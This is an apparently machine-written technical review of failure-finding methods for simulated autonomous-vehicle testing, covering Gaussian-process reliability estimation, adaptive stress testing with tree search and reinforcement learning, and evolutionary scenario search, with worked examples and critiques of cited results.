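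To improve the estimate of the failure rate, the tester should run C, because a wrong label there affects a tenth of all driving. But if someone later corrects the base distribution, these runs may prove to be in the wrong places. Giving common scenarios more weight may also cause the tester to miss some failures. On a simulated 23-bar truss, Yeh found that methods choosing points close to the most likely failure left other failing points labelled safe, and so underestimated the failure rate. Yeh suggests the weighting by frequency as one cause but did not test it separately.

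### A car that sometimes decides not to go

A driving test run may have no safety margin to measure, a problem that doesn't usually arise with bridges and beams. Sadeghi, Mueller and Redford (2022), in *An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions*, consider a car waiting to join a main road at a T-junction while another approaches at constant speed. If the waiting car joins, the tester can measure how close the two come. If it stays put because its controller classifies the gap as unsafe, the run isn't a failure, but there is no distance to measure.

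Each scenario has two parameters, the approaching car's starting distance and its speed v. The car under test starts from rest and accelerates at a constant rate a until it matches v. This takes v/a seconds, in which it covers v²/2a metres and the other car covers v²/a, so the gap shrinks by v²/2a. The car under test can calculate this too and waits if the remaining gap would be too small, so it fails only when the other car is beyond the range of its sensors.

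With invented numbers, let the sensors reach 100 metres, the acceleration be 3 metres per second squared and the required distance be 20 metres. A car approaching at 30 metres per second closes the gap by 150 metres. The outcome then depends on where it starts:

- If it starts less than 100 metres away, the waiting car sees it and stays put, so the margin is undefined.
- Between 100 and 170 metres, the waiting car does not see it and pulls out, and the run fails.
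- Beyond 170 metres, the waiting car pulls out and keeps a safe distance.

Recording a fixed safe margin whenever the car stays put is a simple remedy, but it creates an artificial jump in the margin at 100 metres, from clearly safe to clearly failing. To fit this jump, the Gaussian process needs a very short length scale, so each run gives little information about nearby scenarios, even where the margin changes smoothly.

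Sadeghi and colleagues use two Gaussian processes instead. One estimates the probability that the margin is defined. The other predicts the margin and learns only from runs that have one. The probability of failure is the product of the two results:

P(failure) = P(defined) × P(margin below zero, if defined).

The method runs the candidate scenario whose label is most likely to be wrong. When every margin is defined, this is the U rule. Suppose the second model gives an 84% chance that a scenario's margin, if defined, is below zero. If the margin is almost certainly defined, the scenario is labeled "failing" with about a 16% chance of error. If the margin has only a 60% chance of being defined, the probability of failure is about 50%, and the label is as likely to be wrong as right.

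Sadeghi and colleagues started with 12 runs and stopped when no candidate had more than a 2% chance of a wrong label and the sampling error was below 10%. Over five repeats, the method used 81 runs on average, with a standard deviation of 21. It estimated a failure rate of 3.8%, close to the exact value of 3.82%. Two baselines had not met the stopping rule after 150 rounds: AK-MCS using the fixed safe margin, and a single Gaussian process that learned only whether each run failed.

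By then, however, both baselines had estimated the failure rate about as well, at 3.7% and 3.5%. The main advantage of the two-part model was that the tester could use it to tell when to stop. The classifier had also learned the border accurately, but its predicted chance of error stayed too high, probably because a pass-or-fail result carries less information than a distance.

The team did not compare the method with plain Monte Carlo, but the formula for sampling error allows a rough comparison. Random testing would need 5,000 runs to reach the reported error of 7.1%, about 60 times as many as the method used. It would find a first failure in 26 runs on average, so there would be little reason to fit a model just to find one. The experiment shows that the method can handle undefined outcomes, but not that it works on full driving software, because the "controller" is a short formula with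 two inputs.

### Many parameters and sudden jumps

A Gaussian process relies on runs that are similar to the scenario it predicts, and such runs become rarer as the number of parameters grows. Suppose each parameter varies with a standard deviation of 1 and the length scale is 2. With two parameters, a typical pair of random scenarios has a correlation of about 0.6, so each run helps to predict many others. With the 92 sensor errors in the intersection experiment of Wang and colleagues, the correlation is about 1 in 10 billion, so a run is almost no help in predicting other scenarios.

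Longer length scales can help if the margin changes smoothly or depends on only a few of the parameters. In Yeh's tests, a method that chose runs from a candidate set met the stopping rule on a smooth formula with 100 inputs. It chose several runs at a time, treating each prediction as a result before choosing the next, which lets a tester use many machines at once. Other researchers confine the search to a few combinations of parameters, as *AutoODD* (2025) describes in its review of the field. High-dimensional scenario spaces can also be difficult for methods that don't use Gaussian processes. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners name them as a key limitation of one that estimates failure rates by generating steadily more dangerous scenarios.

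A standard Gaussian process also becomes slow to fit with thousands of runs, because the fitting time grows with the cube of their number. If fitting 100 runs takes a millisecond, fitting 10,000 takes about 17 minutes, and AK-MCS refits the model after every run. Testers who can do more runs may prefer to do the early ones in a faster simulator, or use a neural network as the surrogate inside a genetic algorithm.

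Sudden jumps in the margin are harder to handle. The two-part model covers a jump between a defined and an undefined margin, but not a jump between two defined margins, which can occur when a tiny change in speed makes a planner switch from braking to swerving. Schütt and colleagues describe experiments by Mori and others on a neural network for perception, in which predictions between the points of a regular test grid had a high error rate. A finer grid helped at first, but below a certain spacing the errors stopped decreasing because the network's outliers were too narrow for tests at neighbouring points to reveal. A Gaussian process also relies on neighbouring points.

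### Failure regions missing from the map

A controller may fail in several unconnected parts of the scenario space, and learning one border precisely does not reveal the others. Sadeghi and colleagues also tested a formula with one input, whose failing values form two separate strips of nearly equal width. The version of AK-MCS with the fixed safe margin met its stopping rule after about 20 runs, but it estimated a failure rate of 1.9%, about half the true 3.7%. It scored 0.66 out of 1 for locating the failures, which is what a model would score if it found only one of the two strips.

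Yeh measured this problem on formulas with several failure regions, counting a region as learned if its estimated probability was between half and twice the true value. The results depended on how the computer searched for the next run. A method that climbed from several starting points to the nearest peak of the selection score left a region unlearned in 59 of 60 searches. Choosing from a fixed candidate set left regions unlearned less often. Across all methods, 198 searches left a region unlearned, and all of them underestimated the failure rate. Of these, 181 used up their budget without meeting the stopping rule, which would warn the tester. The other 17 met the stopping rule with estimates between 38% and 89% of the true rate, and 13 of them had used a candidate set.

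Early runs may give no sign of a very small failing region. At the T-junction, there is a 63% chance that none of the 12 starting runs fails, but margins shrink towards part of the failing region, so even safe runs help the search find it. Now suppose a controller misreads a lane marking only within a narrow range of sun angles. Runs on either side of that range have comfortable margins, so the model predicts a comfortable margin between them with a small standard deviation. U is well above 2, and the tester never runs the failing scenario. If such failures occur once in 100,000 runs, a set of 5,000 candidates has a 95% chance of containing none, in which case even a perfect surrogate would give an estimated failure rate of zero.

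The standard deviation is reliable only if the model's assumptions about smoothness are right. Jaber and colleagues try to reduce this dependence by leaving out each run in turn, predicting it from the rest, and widening the model's intervals according to the errors. In theory, the intervals then contain the true result at a guaranteed rate even if the margin doesn't follow a Gaussian process. But the guarantee holds only if the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and AK-MCS chooses each run based on earlier results. The rate is also an average over scenarios, so intervals that are right 90% of the time can still be wrong for every scenario in a region that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

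Yeh recommends checking that the chosen runs cover the different failure regions, whatever rule was used to select them. Yeh could check this because the formulas specify where each region lies. Someone testing a driving controller doesn't know where the regions are, so they have to run some simulations where the surrogate predicts no failure.

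## Monte Carlo tree search: finding a likely collision at a pedestrian crossing

A Gaussian process is little help when the tester picks new disturbances at every step of a run, because each run then has too many parameters. *Adaptive stress testing* treats such a run as a series of decisions. At each time step, a search algorithm chooses the next disturbance, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in the car's sensors, and the simulator advances a fraction of a second. Over many runs, the algorithm learns which early disturbances tend to lead to a crash.

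The method looks for the most likely failure under the base distribution. Finding just any failure would be too easy, because a simulated pedestrian who may do anything can always run into the side of a car.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues developed the method to find near mid-air collisions in a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2020). Given equal computing time, their tree search found near-collisions in a growing share of 100 simulated encounters, while random simulation found none.

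### A reward for likely collisions

If the disturbances are independent from one step to the next, the likelihood of a whole run is the product of the likelihoods of its disturbances:

p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(x_T).

The search should find the failing run for which this product is largest. Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum of rewards, so Lee and colleagues use the logarithm of each step's likelihood as the reward for that step. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the failing run with the highest total reward is the most likely one.

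Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They used a slightly different reward:

| What happens at a step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian | 0 |
| Time runs out without a collision | −10,000 − 1,000 × distance to the nearest pedestrian in metres |
| Anything else | −ln(1 + M) |

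M, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how unusual the disturbance is. For independent components, it is the square root of the sum of their squares, with each component first divided by its standard deviation. If the pedestrian holds course and the sensors make no errors, M is zero and the step adds no penalty.

With these numbers, any collision scores higher than any run without one. Even 100 steps with an implausibly high M of 100 lower the score by only about 460, while ending without a collision subtracts at least 10,000. The distance term guides the search before it has found a collision, since a run that ends 2 metres from the pedestrian scores 3,000 more than one that ends 5 metres away.

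However, ln(1 + M) is only a rough proxy for likelihood. One disturbance with M = 10 reduces the reward by 2.4, while ten disturbances with M = 1 reduce it by 6.9, so the single large one scores higher. Under the normal distribution that Koren and colleagues assume, each disturbance lowers the log-likelihood by M²/2, which is 50 for the large disturbance and 5 for the ten small ones together, so the ten small ones are far more likely. A higher reward at the crossing therefore does not always mean a more likely collision. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, recommend a reward proportional to the log-likelihood, which avoids this problem.

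### Returning to an earlier point in a run

To find out which decision mattered, the search has to return to the same moment in a run and try a different decision. Large simulators often consist of many programs, each with its own memory, and may have no function for saving and restoring their combined state.

Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A simulator computes these numbers from a starting integer, called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The tester sets and records a new seed before every step. To return to step 40, the tester restarts the simulator and replays the first 40 seeds. The tester doesn't need to see the simulator's internal state or even the disturbances. But the simulator must report how likely the disturbances were, whether a failure occurred and how close the run came to one.

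Replaying saves no simulator time, because the first 40 steps take as long as they did originally. It also requires every random process in the simulation to depend on the seeds. If the driving software under test sometimes reacts a few milliseconds later on a busy computer, the same seeds can lead to a different situation.

### The four steps of the tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* stores what it has learned in a tree. The root is the start of the run, each branch is a seed the search has tried, and each path from the root is the beginning of at least one run. The search repeats four steps:

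1. Starting at the root, follow branches already in the tree, choosing one at each point by the rules below.
2. On reaching a situation that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Finish the run with random seeds, so that the remaining disturbances come from the base distribution.
4. Add up the rewards and use the total to update the average score of every branch on the path.

When choosing among existing branches, the search takes the one with the highest value of

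Q + c √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average total reward from that point on in runs that took the branch, n is the number of times the search has taken it, and N is the number of visits to the point where the branches divide. The second term is large for branches with few visits, and the constant c sets how much this matters. The sum is called an upper confidence bound because it is an optimistic estimate of how good the branch might be.

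This rule alone would fail at the crossing. There are so many possible seeds that the search could try a new one on every visit and never learn anything about the old ones. *Progressive widening* prevents this by allowing a new branch only while the number of existing branches is below

k N^α,

where k and α are constants and α is less than 1. The limit grows with the number of visits, but more slowly.

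In this invented example, k and α are both 0.5, c is 1,000, and the rewards are those of the crossing. The search has reached a point for the 36th time, so the point can have at most 0.5 × √36 = 3 branches. It already has three, so the search must choose one of them.

| Branch | Earlier visits | Average reward | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | −11,200 | 395 | −10,805 |
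| B | 9 | −11,500 | 631 | −10,869 |
| C | 3 | −11,800 | 1,093 | −10,707 |

The search takes branch C because three visits are too few to judge it, even though the pedestrian has ended up farther from the car there on average. With c = 100, the search would take branch A. On the 37th visit, the limit rises to 3.04, so the search tries a fourth seed.

The constants also determine how far into a run the tree reaches. Lee and colleagues used k = 0.5, α = 0.85 and 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps for each aircraft encounter. With those values, the root can have about 320 branches. If the visits are spread evenly, each branch gets about six, and the tree controls only the first three or four steps, after which the seeds are random. In practice, the search visits good branches more often and so goes deeper along them, but much of each run is still random. Lee and colleagues therefore record the best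 complete run separately, since it would otherwise be lost if its decisive steps were in the random part.

Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, propose finishing each run with a learned policy that favours failures instead of with random seeds. They also add the closing speed between the car and the other road user to the reward, in a form that speeds up learning without changing which run is best.

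### A car that ignores people on the pavement

In Koren and colleagues' experiment, a car drives at 25 miles per hour towards a crossing on a two-lane road with no other traffic. The system under test is a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead at a safe distance. The modified version treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the car ahead, so it normally stops at the crossing, but it ignores anyone who hasn't stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that this is "not a safe model", since their aim was to test the search.

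At every step, the search controls six numbers for each pedestrian: two components of acceleration and four errors in the car's sensor readings of the pedestrian's position and speed. A run has up to 100 steps, so with one pedestrian the search controls up to 600 numbers. The car smooths its sensor readings before using them, so a single error has less effect than several in a row.

The team compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The network receives the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the program samples the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make disturbances that led to higher rewards more likely.

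They tried three starting positions, measured from the centre of the car's lane. They compared the methods by the number of simulator steps, which took up most of the computing time, because the two programs were too different to compare by running time or number of iterations.

| Starting position | Tree search, as reported | Tree search, average for one search | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
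| One pedestrian, 2 m away | 491,000,000 | 4,910,000 | 800,000 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 1,850,000 | 18,500 | 800,000 |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1,610,000,000 | 16,100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Koren and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps that Monte Carlo tree search needed. This matches their reported figures for the pedestrian 2 metres away and for the two pedestrians, but deep reinforcement learning needed 43% of the steps with the pedestrian 4 metres away.

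The reported step counts for tree search are also 100 times the average of 100 separate searches. The paper explains that this many steps are needed for confidence in the results, but it doesn't multiply the figures for deep reinforcement learning, which also depends on chance. When only a single tree search is counted, deep reinforcement learning is only 6 times faster with the pedestrian 2 metres away and 16 times faster with two pedestrians. With the pedestrian 4 metres away, tree search is 43 times faster.

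Even the single-search figures aren't quite comparable. The count for tree search ends at the first collision, while the count for deep reinforcement learning continues until the network has settled on a solution, which may be long after it first caused a collision.

The experiment also has no comparison with plain Monte Carlo. The pedestrian who starts 4 metres away walks into the car's path without any disturbance, so random simulation would probably have found that collision quickly too. The other two starting positions are better tests of a search for rare failures, but without random runs, the number of steps either method saved is unknown.

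### Why seeds make collisions look less likely

The neural network also found collisions with higher rewards. Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree search's rewards with all sensor errors set to zero, to see how much of the difference came from the errors.

| Starting position | Tree search | Tree search without sensor errors | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m away | −131 | −71 | −62 |
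| One pedestrian, 4 m away | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | −161 | −104 | −52 |

The sensor errors account for most of the difference with one pedestrian and about half with two. They were mostly irrelevant to the collisions, but the tree search could not remove them. A seed sets all six numbers, so the search can't keep a useful acceleration while changing the sensor error to zero. It can only try another seed, which changes all six. Neighbouring seeds also produce unrelated disturbances, so the search can't improve a good disturbance by adjusting its seed slightly.

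The penalty for this adds up over a run. When six components vary normally, M averages about 2.3, which lowers the score by about 1.2 per step. A run of 100 steps in which nothing unusual happens would therefore score about −120, close to the tree search's −131 for the pedestrian 2 metres away. The neural network can reduce each component separately until only the disturbances that cause the crash remain.

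With two pedestrians, a single seed controls both. In the tree search's solution, the first pedestrian accelerates hard towards the far side of the road, apparently because the seeds that move the second pedestrian into the car's path also move the first. In the neural network's solution, the first pedestrian changes direction slightly and then walks on steadily while the second is hit.

The neural network also had the advantage of access to the positions and speeds inside the simulator. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) replaced it with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the run. At each step, this network receives only the starting conditions and the last disturbance it chose, so it doesn't need the simulator's internal state. A single network can also cover a range of starting positions and speeds, whereas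 tree search has to start again for each starting condition.

### Collisions the car could not have avoided

Even a likely collision may not help developers improve the car. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for two of the three collisions they found, one with a pedestrian starting 2 metres away and one with two pedestrians, and say that these give no reason to change the car. The most useful collision, with the pedestrian starting 4 metres away, was also the easiest to find. They blame the car for this one because the car starts to react too late, and they suggest making it watch for people beyond the kerb.

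The distance term may encourage unhelpful collisions because it uses the distance at the end of the run, not the smallest distance during it. If the car passes within 20 centimetres of a pedestrian and drives on for two seconds, it ends more than 20 metres away and the run scores below −30,000. If it stops properly 3 metres short of the pedestrian, the run scores about −13,000. The search therefore favours runs in which the car has stopped, and the easiest way to produce a collision is then for the pedestrian to walk into the car. Lee and colleagues used the smallest distance in their aircraft experiments.

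Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, tried to exclude such collisions with a formal definition of blame. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that calculates a safe distance from the road users' speeds, reaction times and braking ability. Once the distance becomes unsafe, each road user must respond properly, for example by braking at least at a set rate. A collision counts as a failure only if the car responded improperly in more than a chosen share of the time steps. This share also replaces distance as the guide for runs without a qualifying collision. (The printed formula subtracts the share, which would steer the search away from bad driving, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

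They trained a neural network on the crossing with one pedestrian and sampled 1,000 runs with each reward. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new reward, the car responded improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors caused the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping.

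Corso and colleagues warn that other settings in the rules would lead to different failures. They set the reaction time to zero because their simulated car has no delay. A tester who sets the required braking too low will excuse a car that should have braked harder.

### One kind of failure, twenty-five times

Corso and colleagues also dealt with mode collapse. They placed two cars, one behind the other, on a road with a pedestrian on each side of the crossing. A run failed if the cars came too close to each other or the leading car came too close to a pedestrian. They set the tree search to return its 25 best failures.

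To reward variety, the program gives each failure a bonus for differing from the best failures found so far. To measure this difference, it divides each path into the same number of segments, finds the centre of each segment, and averages the distances between corresponding centres. Failures in which people and cars move along similar paths earn almost no bonus.

| Kind of failure | Ordinary reward | With the bonus for variety |
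|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks up to the stopped car | 25 | 15 |
| Leading car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two faults that the ordinary search had missed in the same number of iterations. But 15 of the 25 failures still involved a pedestrian approaching a stopped car, because many paths can lead to the same kind of failure. Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards to later work. A combined reward could exclude failures like those 15 and use the bonus to separate the remaining faults.

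### Searching without a distance

Some failures, such as a traffic violation that occurs only after several unrelated events, have no obvious distance to measure. Without the distance term, every run that doesn't fail receives the same large penalty, so only the reward for likely disturbances distinguishes these runs. That reward can be misleading, because a mature controller usually handles likely disturbances.

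In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) tested Go-Explore, a method originally developed for video games with rare rewards. Go-Explore saves the points it reaches in each run. To start a new run, it picks a saved point, favouring those with high estimated values or few visits, replays the disturbances that led there, and continues with random ones. It also saves any new point it reaches. If it reaches a saved point with a better score or in fewer steps, the better version replaces the old one.

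To treat the simulator as a black box, the method identifies each point in a run only by the step number and a rounded version of the latest disturbance. Two runs can share this label even if the pedestrian is already in the road in one and still on the pavement in the other, and the method keeps only one of them.

They compared the three methods on the crossing, giving each the same number of training rounds.

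| Task | Distance term | Length of run | Methods that found a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 4 m away | Yes | 50 steps of 0.1 s | All three, with the likeliest from deep reinforcement learning |
| Pedestrian 6 m away | No | 50 steps of 0.1 s | Tree search and Go-Explore, with the likelier from tree search |
| Pedestrian 6 m away | No | 100 steps of 0.05 s | Go-Explore only |

The neural network was best with the distance term but useless without it, because its training then reinforces only likely disturbances until a run crashes. Tree search and Go-Explore both keep trying branches they have rarely used, so they can find a collision without the distance term to guide them.

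The runs with more steps cover the same five seconds of driving. Koren and Kochenderfer attribute their greater difficulty to the number of steps, since more decisions create more possible sequences. The shorter steps may also have made random collisions less common. If each random acceleration is as large as before but lasts half as long, the accelerations cancel out more over the run, and the pedestrian's speed and position stray about 30% less from their usual course.

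On the task with the distance term, tree search improved little after its first collision, perhaps partly because of its settings. The exploration constant was 100, while each metre of distance changed the reward by 10,000, so unless the software rescaled the rewards, the exploration term usually counted only as much as a centimetre or two of distance. Progressive widening would still have added new branches, but the exploration term would have done little to send the search back to old ones with poor averages. Koren and Kochenderfer do not report repeating the searches, so the ranking of the methods could also be partly due to chance.

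### Using human judgement of danger

The likelihood term can be unavailable too. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, tested a controller on a three-lane highway where every vehicle chooses among five actions: change lane left or right, accelerate, brake or carry on. The search controls the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test. Du and Driggs-Campbell had no probability model for these choices, which depend on what the other vehicles are doing, so they replaced the likelihood with human judgement.

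People labelled moments from earlier simulated runs as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learned to predict the labels. The network also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The reward depends mainly on the predicted danger when uncertainty is low, and more on the distance to the vehicle ahead when it is high.

They ran the tree search from two starting situations and checked the failures against the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In one situation, the median share of a run that the car spent breaking the rules rose from 21% with the distance reward to 32% with the human labels, and it also rose in the other. They also tried a reward based on the controller's own estimates, which treated a moment as critical if the controller rated the best action much higher than the average one, but this improved results only slightly. The gap between the best and average action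 can be large when a car is boxed in by traffic at a safe distance, because it may have only one good action, and the gap disappears when a crash is unavoidable, because all actions look equally bad.

These searches find failures that involve more bad driving, which may give engineers more to correct. But the searches no longer favour likely failures, so a tester has to judge separately whether eight surrounding drivers would ever behave that way.

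### A tree search through Hong Kong traffic

Li, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, extended the method from a single crossing to city traffic. They imported maps of four accident-prone areas of Hong Kong into SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, and added random traffic. The tree search controls one vehicle by choosing from a fixed set of steering and acceleration combinations, while the other vehicles follow the simulator's driver models and react to it.

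A collision increases the reward, with a bonus if it differs from earlier ones. Harsh acceleration, sharp turns and leaving the centre of the lane reduce the reward. Unrealistic conflicts also reduce it, and realism is measured by the time left before a collision and the braking needed to avoid it.

They also changed how the search chooses branches. Near the root, it uses the upper confidence bound. Deeper in the tree, or once it has visited all the branches often enough, it subtracts the exploration term instead of adding it:

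Q − c √(ln N / n).

This lower confidence bound favours branches that have reliably done well. In the three-branch example, the scores would be −11,595 for A, −12,131 for B and −12,893 for C, so the search would take A instead of C.

Over 2,000 searches, the method found a collision 85% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a version without the comfort and realism terms. The method found an average of 428 new collisions per search, compared with 381 for the other version. The paper does not define how much two collisions must differ to count separately.

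Using the lower bound as well as the upper one also cut the penalty for harsh acceleration from 107 to 52. Compared with the search that used only the upper bound, the distance travelled by all vehicles rose by 2% and carbon dioxide emissions fell by 11%. Li and colleagues claim that both increased and that the scenarios therefore became more complex, but their figures support only the increase in distance.

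The high success rate shows that a tree search can make a vehicle cause varied and fairly smooth collisions in busy traffic. It does not mean that the method is good at finding rare failures of a careful driver, because the search drives one of the vehicles in the collision, and that vehicle never crashed when it used the ordinary driver model. To learn about a particular controller, a tester would need to put it in one of the other vehicles and count only the collisions it could have avoided.

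### When a tree suits the problem

Tree search is most useful when the reward has no distance term and the run involves few decisions. The clearest example is the 50-step crossing with no distance term, where tree search succeeded and the neural network did not. A tester can reduce the number of decisions in a longer run by holding each disturbance for several steps, but will then miss failures that need the disturbance to change more quickly.

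Tree search also works well when disturbances come from a short list. If one vehicle has five possible actions, the search can try all five at each point and return to each as often as needed. It doesn't have to use seeds, so it avoids the unwanted sensor errors that lowered its scores at the crossing. With eight such vehicles, there are 5^8 = 390,625 combinations at every step, so progressive widening becomes necessary again.

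Tree search also needs less simulation if the simulator can save a situation and return to it directly, as SUMO can. If a search branches at step 40 of a 50-step run, restoring that point avoids simulating the first 40 steps again. A neural network trained on complete runs doesn't benefit from this, because every run begins at the first step.

A learned policy is the better choice when the tester has a good distance measure, needs to cover many starting positions, or wants to know how small the disturbances can be and still cause a crash. The tester can also combine the two methods. On the 50-step crossing without a distance term, Koren and Kochenderfer used the collision that tree search had found to train a neural network with the backward algorithm, which starts near the crash and works back towards the beginning of the run. The network found a more likely collision than tree search had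 found alone.

Neither method can confirm that its best result is the most likely failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer note that the probability of the true most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other, but warn that a search can converge to a local optimum. Even the true most likely failure is a poor guide to the failure rate. If one sequence of disturbances is ten times as likely as each of 10,000 others that also cause a crash, the others together are 1,000 times as likely as that one.

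## Evolutionary search with a learned failure predictor: driving and parking agents

An *evolutionary search* is often more practical than a tree search when the tester fixes every number before the run starts, because the tree search then has no later decisions to branch on. The best-known form, the genetic algorithm, keeps a population of scenarios, breeds new ones from those that came closest to failure, and discards the rest. It compares scenarios using only one number for each, called the *fitness*, which usually comes from the safety metric.

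### Breeding a crash from two safe scenarios

Suppose a car has an automatic emergency brake and each scenario consists of three numbers: the car's speed, the distance to the point where a pedestrian steps out, and the pedestrian's speed. The pedestrian starts 4 metres to the side of the car's lane, walks into it and freezes. The car begins to brake half a second later, at 7 metres per second squared. The fitness, which the search minimises, is the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian.

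| Scenario | Car speed | Distance ahead | Pedestrian speed | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 m/s | 80 m | 4 m/s | 21.4 m |
| B | 15 m/s | 82 m | 2 m/s | 28.4 m |
| C | 10 m/s | 85 m | 1 m/s | 32.9 m |
| D | 8 m/s | 60 m | 2 m/s | 35.4 m |

One generation then goes as follows:

1. **Selection.** Draw two scenarios at random and keep the fitter one as a parent. Do the same for the other parent. Suppose this gives A and B.
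2. **Crossover.** Cut both lists at the same random point and swap what follows. A cut after the car's speed gives the children (20, 82, 2) and (15, 80, 4).
3. **Mutation.** Change some numbers at random. Suppose the distance in one child falls from 82 to 77 metres, and the pedestrian's speed in the other falls from 4 to 3 metres per second.
4. **Simulation.** Run both children. In (20, 77, 2), the car is 37 metres away when the pedestrian steps out and needs 38.6 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian. In (15, 80, 3), it stops 36.4 metres short.
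5. **Survival.** Keep the best four of the six scenarios, which removes D and the child that stopped safely.

Most of the added danger came from crossover. Scenario A had a fast car, but its pedestrian stepped out early and left the car plenty of room. Scenario B had a slow pedestrian but also a slower car. With the fast car and the slow pedestrian combined, the car would have stopped only 3.4 metres short of the pedestrian even without the mutation. The other child shows that crossover can also make a scenario safer than either parent.

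The collision is fairly mild, because the car has slowed to 17 kilometres per hour when it reaches the pedestrian. The fitness can't guide the search to a worse collision, since the smallest distance is zero in every collision. For a real emergency-braking system, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, count a scenario as critical only if the system detects a pedestrian with more than 50% certainty and the car still hits them at more than 30 kilometres per hour. A search for such scenarios needs to use impact speed as well as distance.

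### Selecting on several objectives with NSGA-II

Adding distance and impact speed together requires deciding how many metres are worth one kilometre per hour. NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for several objectives, avoids this choice because it ranks scenarios by *dominance*. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In this invented example, lower is better on both objectives.

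| Scenario | Smallest distance | Shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | 1.50 s |
| 2 | 2.0 m | 1.20 s |
| 3 | 2.2 m | 1.15 s |
| 4 | 4.0 m | 0.80 s |
| 5 | 5.0 m | 1.60 s |

Scenario 5 is worse than all the others on both objectives, so NSGA-II discards it first. None of the remaining four dominates another, so they form the *Pareto front*. If there is room for only three, NSGA-II compares their *crowding distance*, which measures how far apart a scenario's neighbours on the front are. It keeps scenarios 1 and 4 because they lie at the ends. It also keeps scenario 3, because its neighbours are farther apart (2 metres and 0.4 seconds) than those of scenario 2 (1.2 metres and 0.35 seconds).

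Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, in *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks*, applied NSGA-II in 2016 to a camera system that warns drivers of pedestrians. Each scenario had five numbers: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and position (two coordinates). The search minimised three objectives:

- the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian
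- the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the zone ahead of the car where the system must give its most urgent warning
- the shortest time to collision.

The team kept the objectives separate partly because metres and seconds measure different things. Engineers also wanted several test cases with different combinations of dangerous factors, such as a pedestrian at the edge of the camera's view. A search with a single score would give them only one test case.

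### Discarding children without simulating them

Plain evolution has to simulate every child, including the many harmless ones. In the study of the warning system, a run took about 2 minutes, so a 150-minute search had time for about 75 runs, or seven generations of ten scenarios. *The Pursuit of Diversity* uses a population of 50 over 50 generations. At one 2-minute run per child, that would take 2,500 runs, or about 83 hours.

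Ben Abdessalem and colleagues therefore trained a neural network for each objective to predict its value without a run. They also estimated each network's margin of error, so that the true value should lie within the margin 95% of the time. The margin gives every child an optimistic and a pessimistic value on each objective. The search then fills the next population like this:

1. Rank all scenarios together, using true values for those it has simulated and optimistic values for the rest.
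2. If a simulated scenario ranks best, keep it.
3. If an unsimulated child ranks best, simulate the child with the best pessimistic values and rank everything again.
4. When the population is full, discard the remaining children without running them.

Suppose there is a single objective and the last place would go to a simulated scenario with a smallest distance of 3 metres. A child predicted at 5 ± 1.5 metres can reach 3.5 at best, so the search discards it. A child predicted at 4 ± 2 metres might reach 2, so the search has to simulate it.

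The team estimates that this filter selects the same scenarios as full simulation with a probability of about 97.5%. However, that is the probability that a single prediction is not too pessimistic, and ten children have thirty predictions. If the errors were independent, at least one true value would be better than its optimistic bound in about half of all generations. This would affect the selection only if full simulation would have kept that child.

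The filter reduced the average number of runs per generation from 10 to 7.9. The researchers ran each method 40 times and compared the results by *hypervolume*, the volume of objective space that the best scenarios cover. After the first 50 minutes, the filtered search was better on average than the unfiltered one, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it narrowed after 120 minutes. The clearer benefit was reliability, because the worst filtered search did much better than the worst unfiltered one. This matters to a tester who has time for only one search. From 30 minutes onwards, the filtered search was significantly better than random search.

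These comparisons leave out the 1,000 runs that the team used to train and check the networks. At 2 minutes each, those runs take 33 hours. A 150-minute search saves about 20 runs, so it would take about 50 searches to save 1,000 runs.

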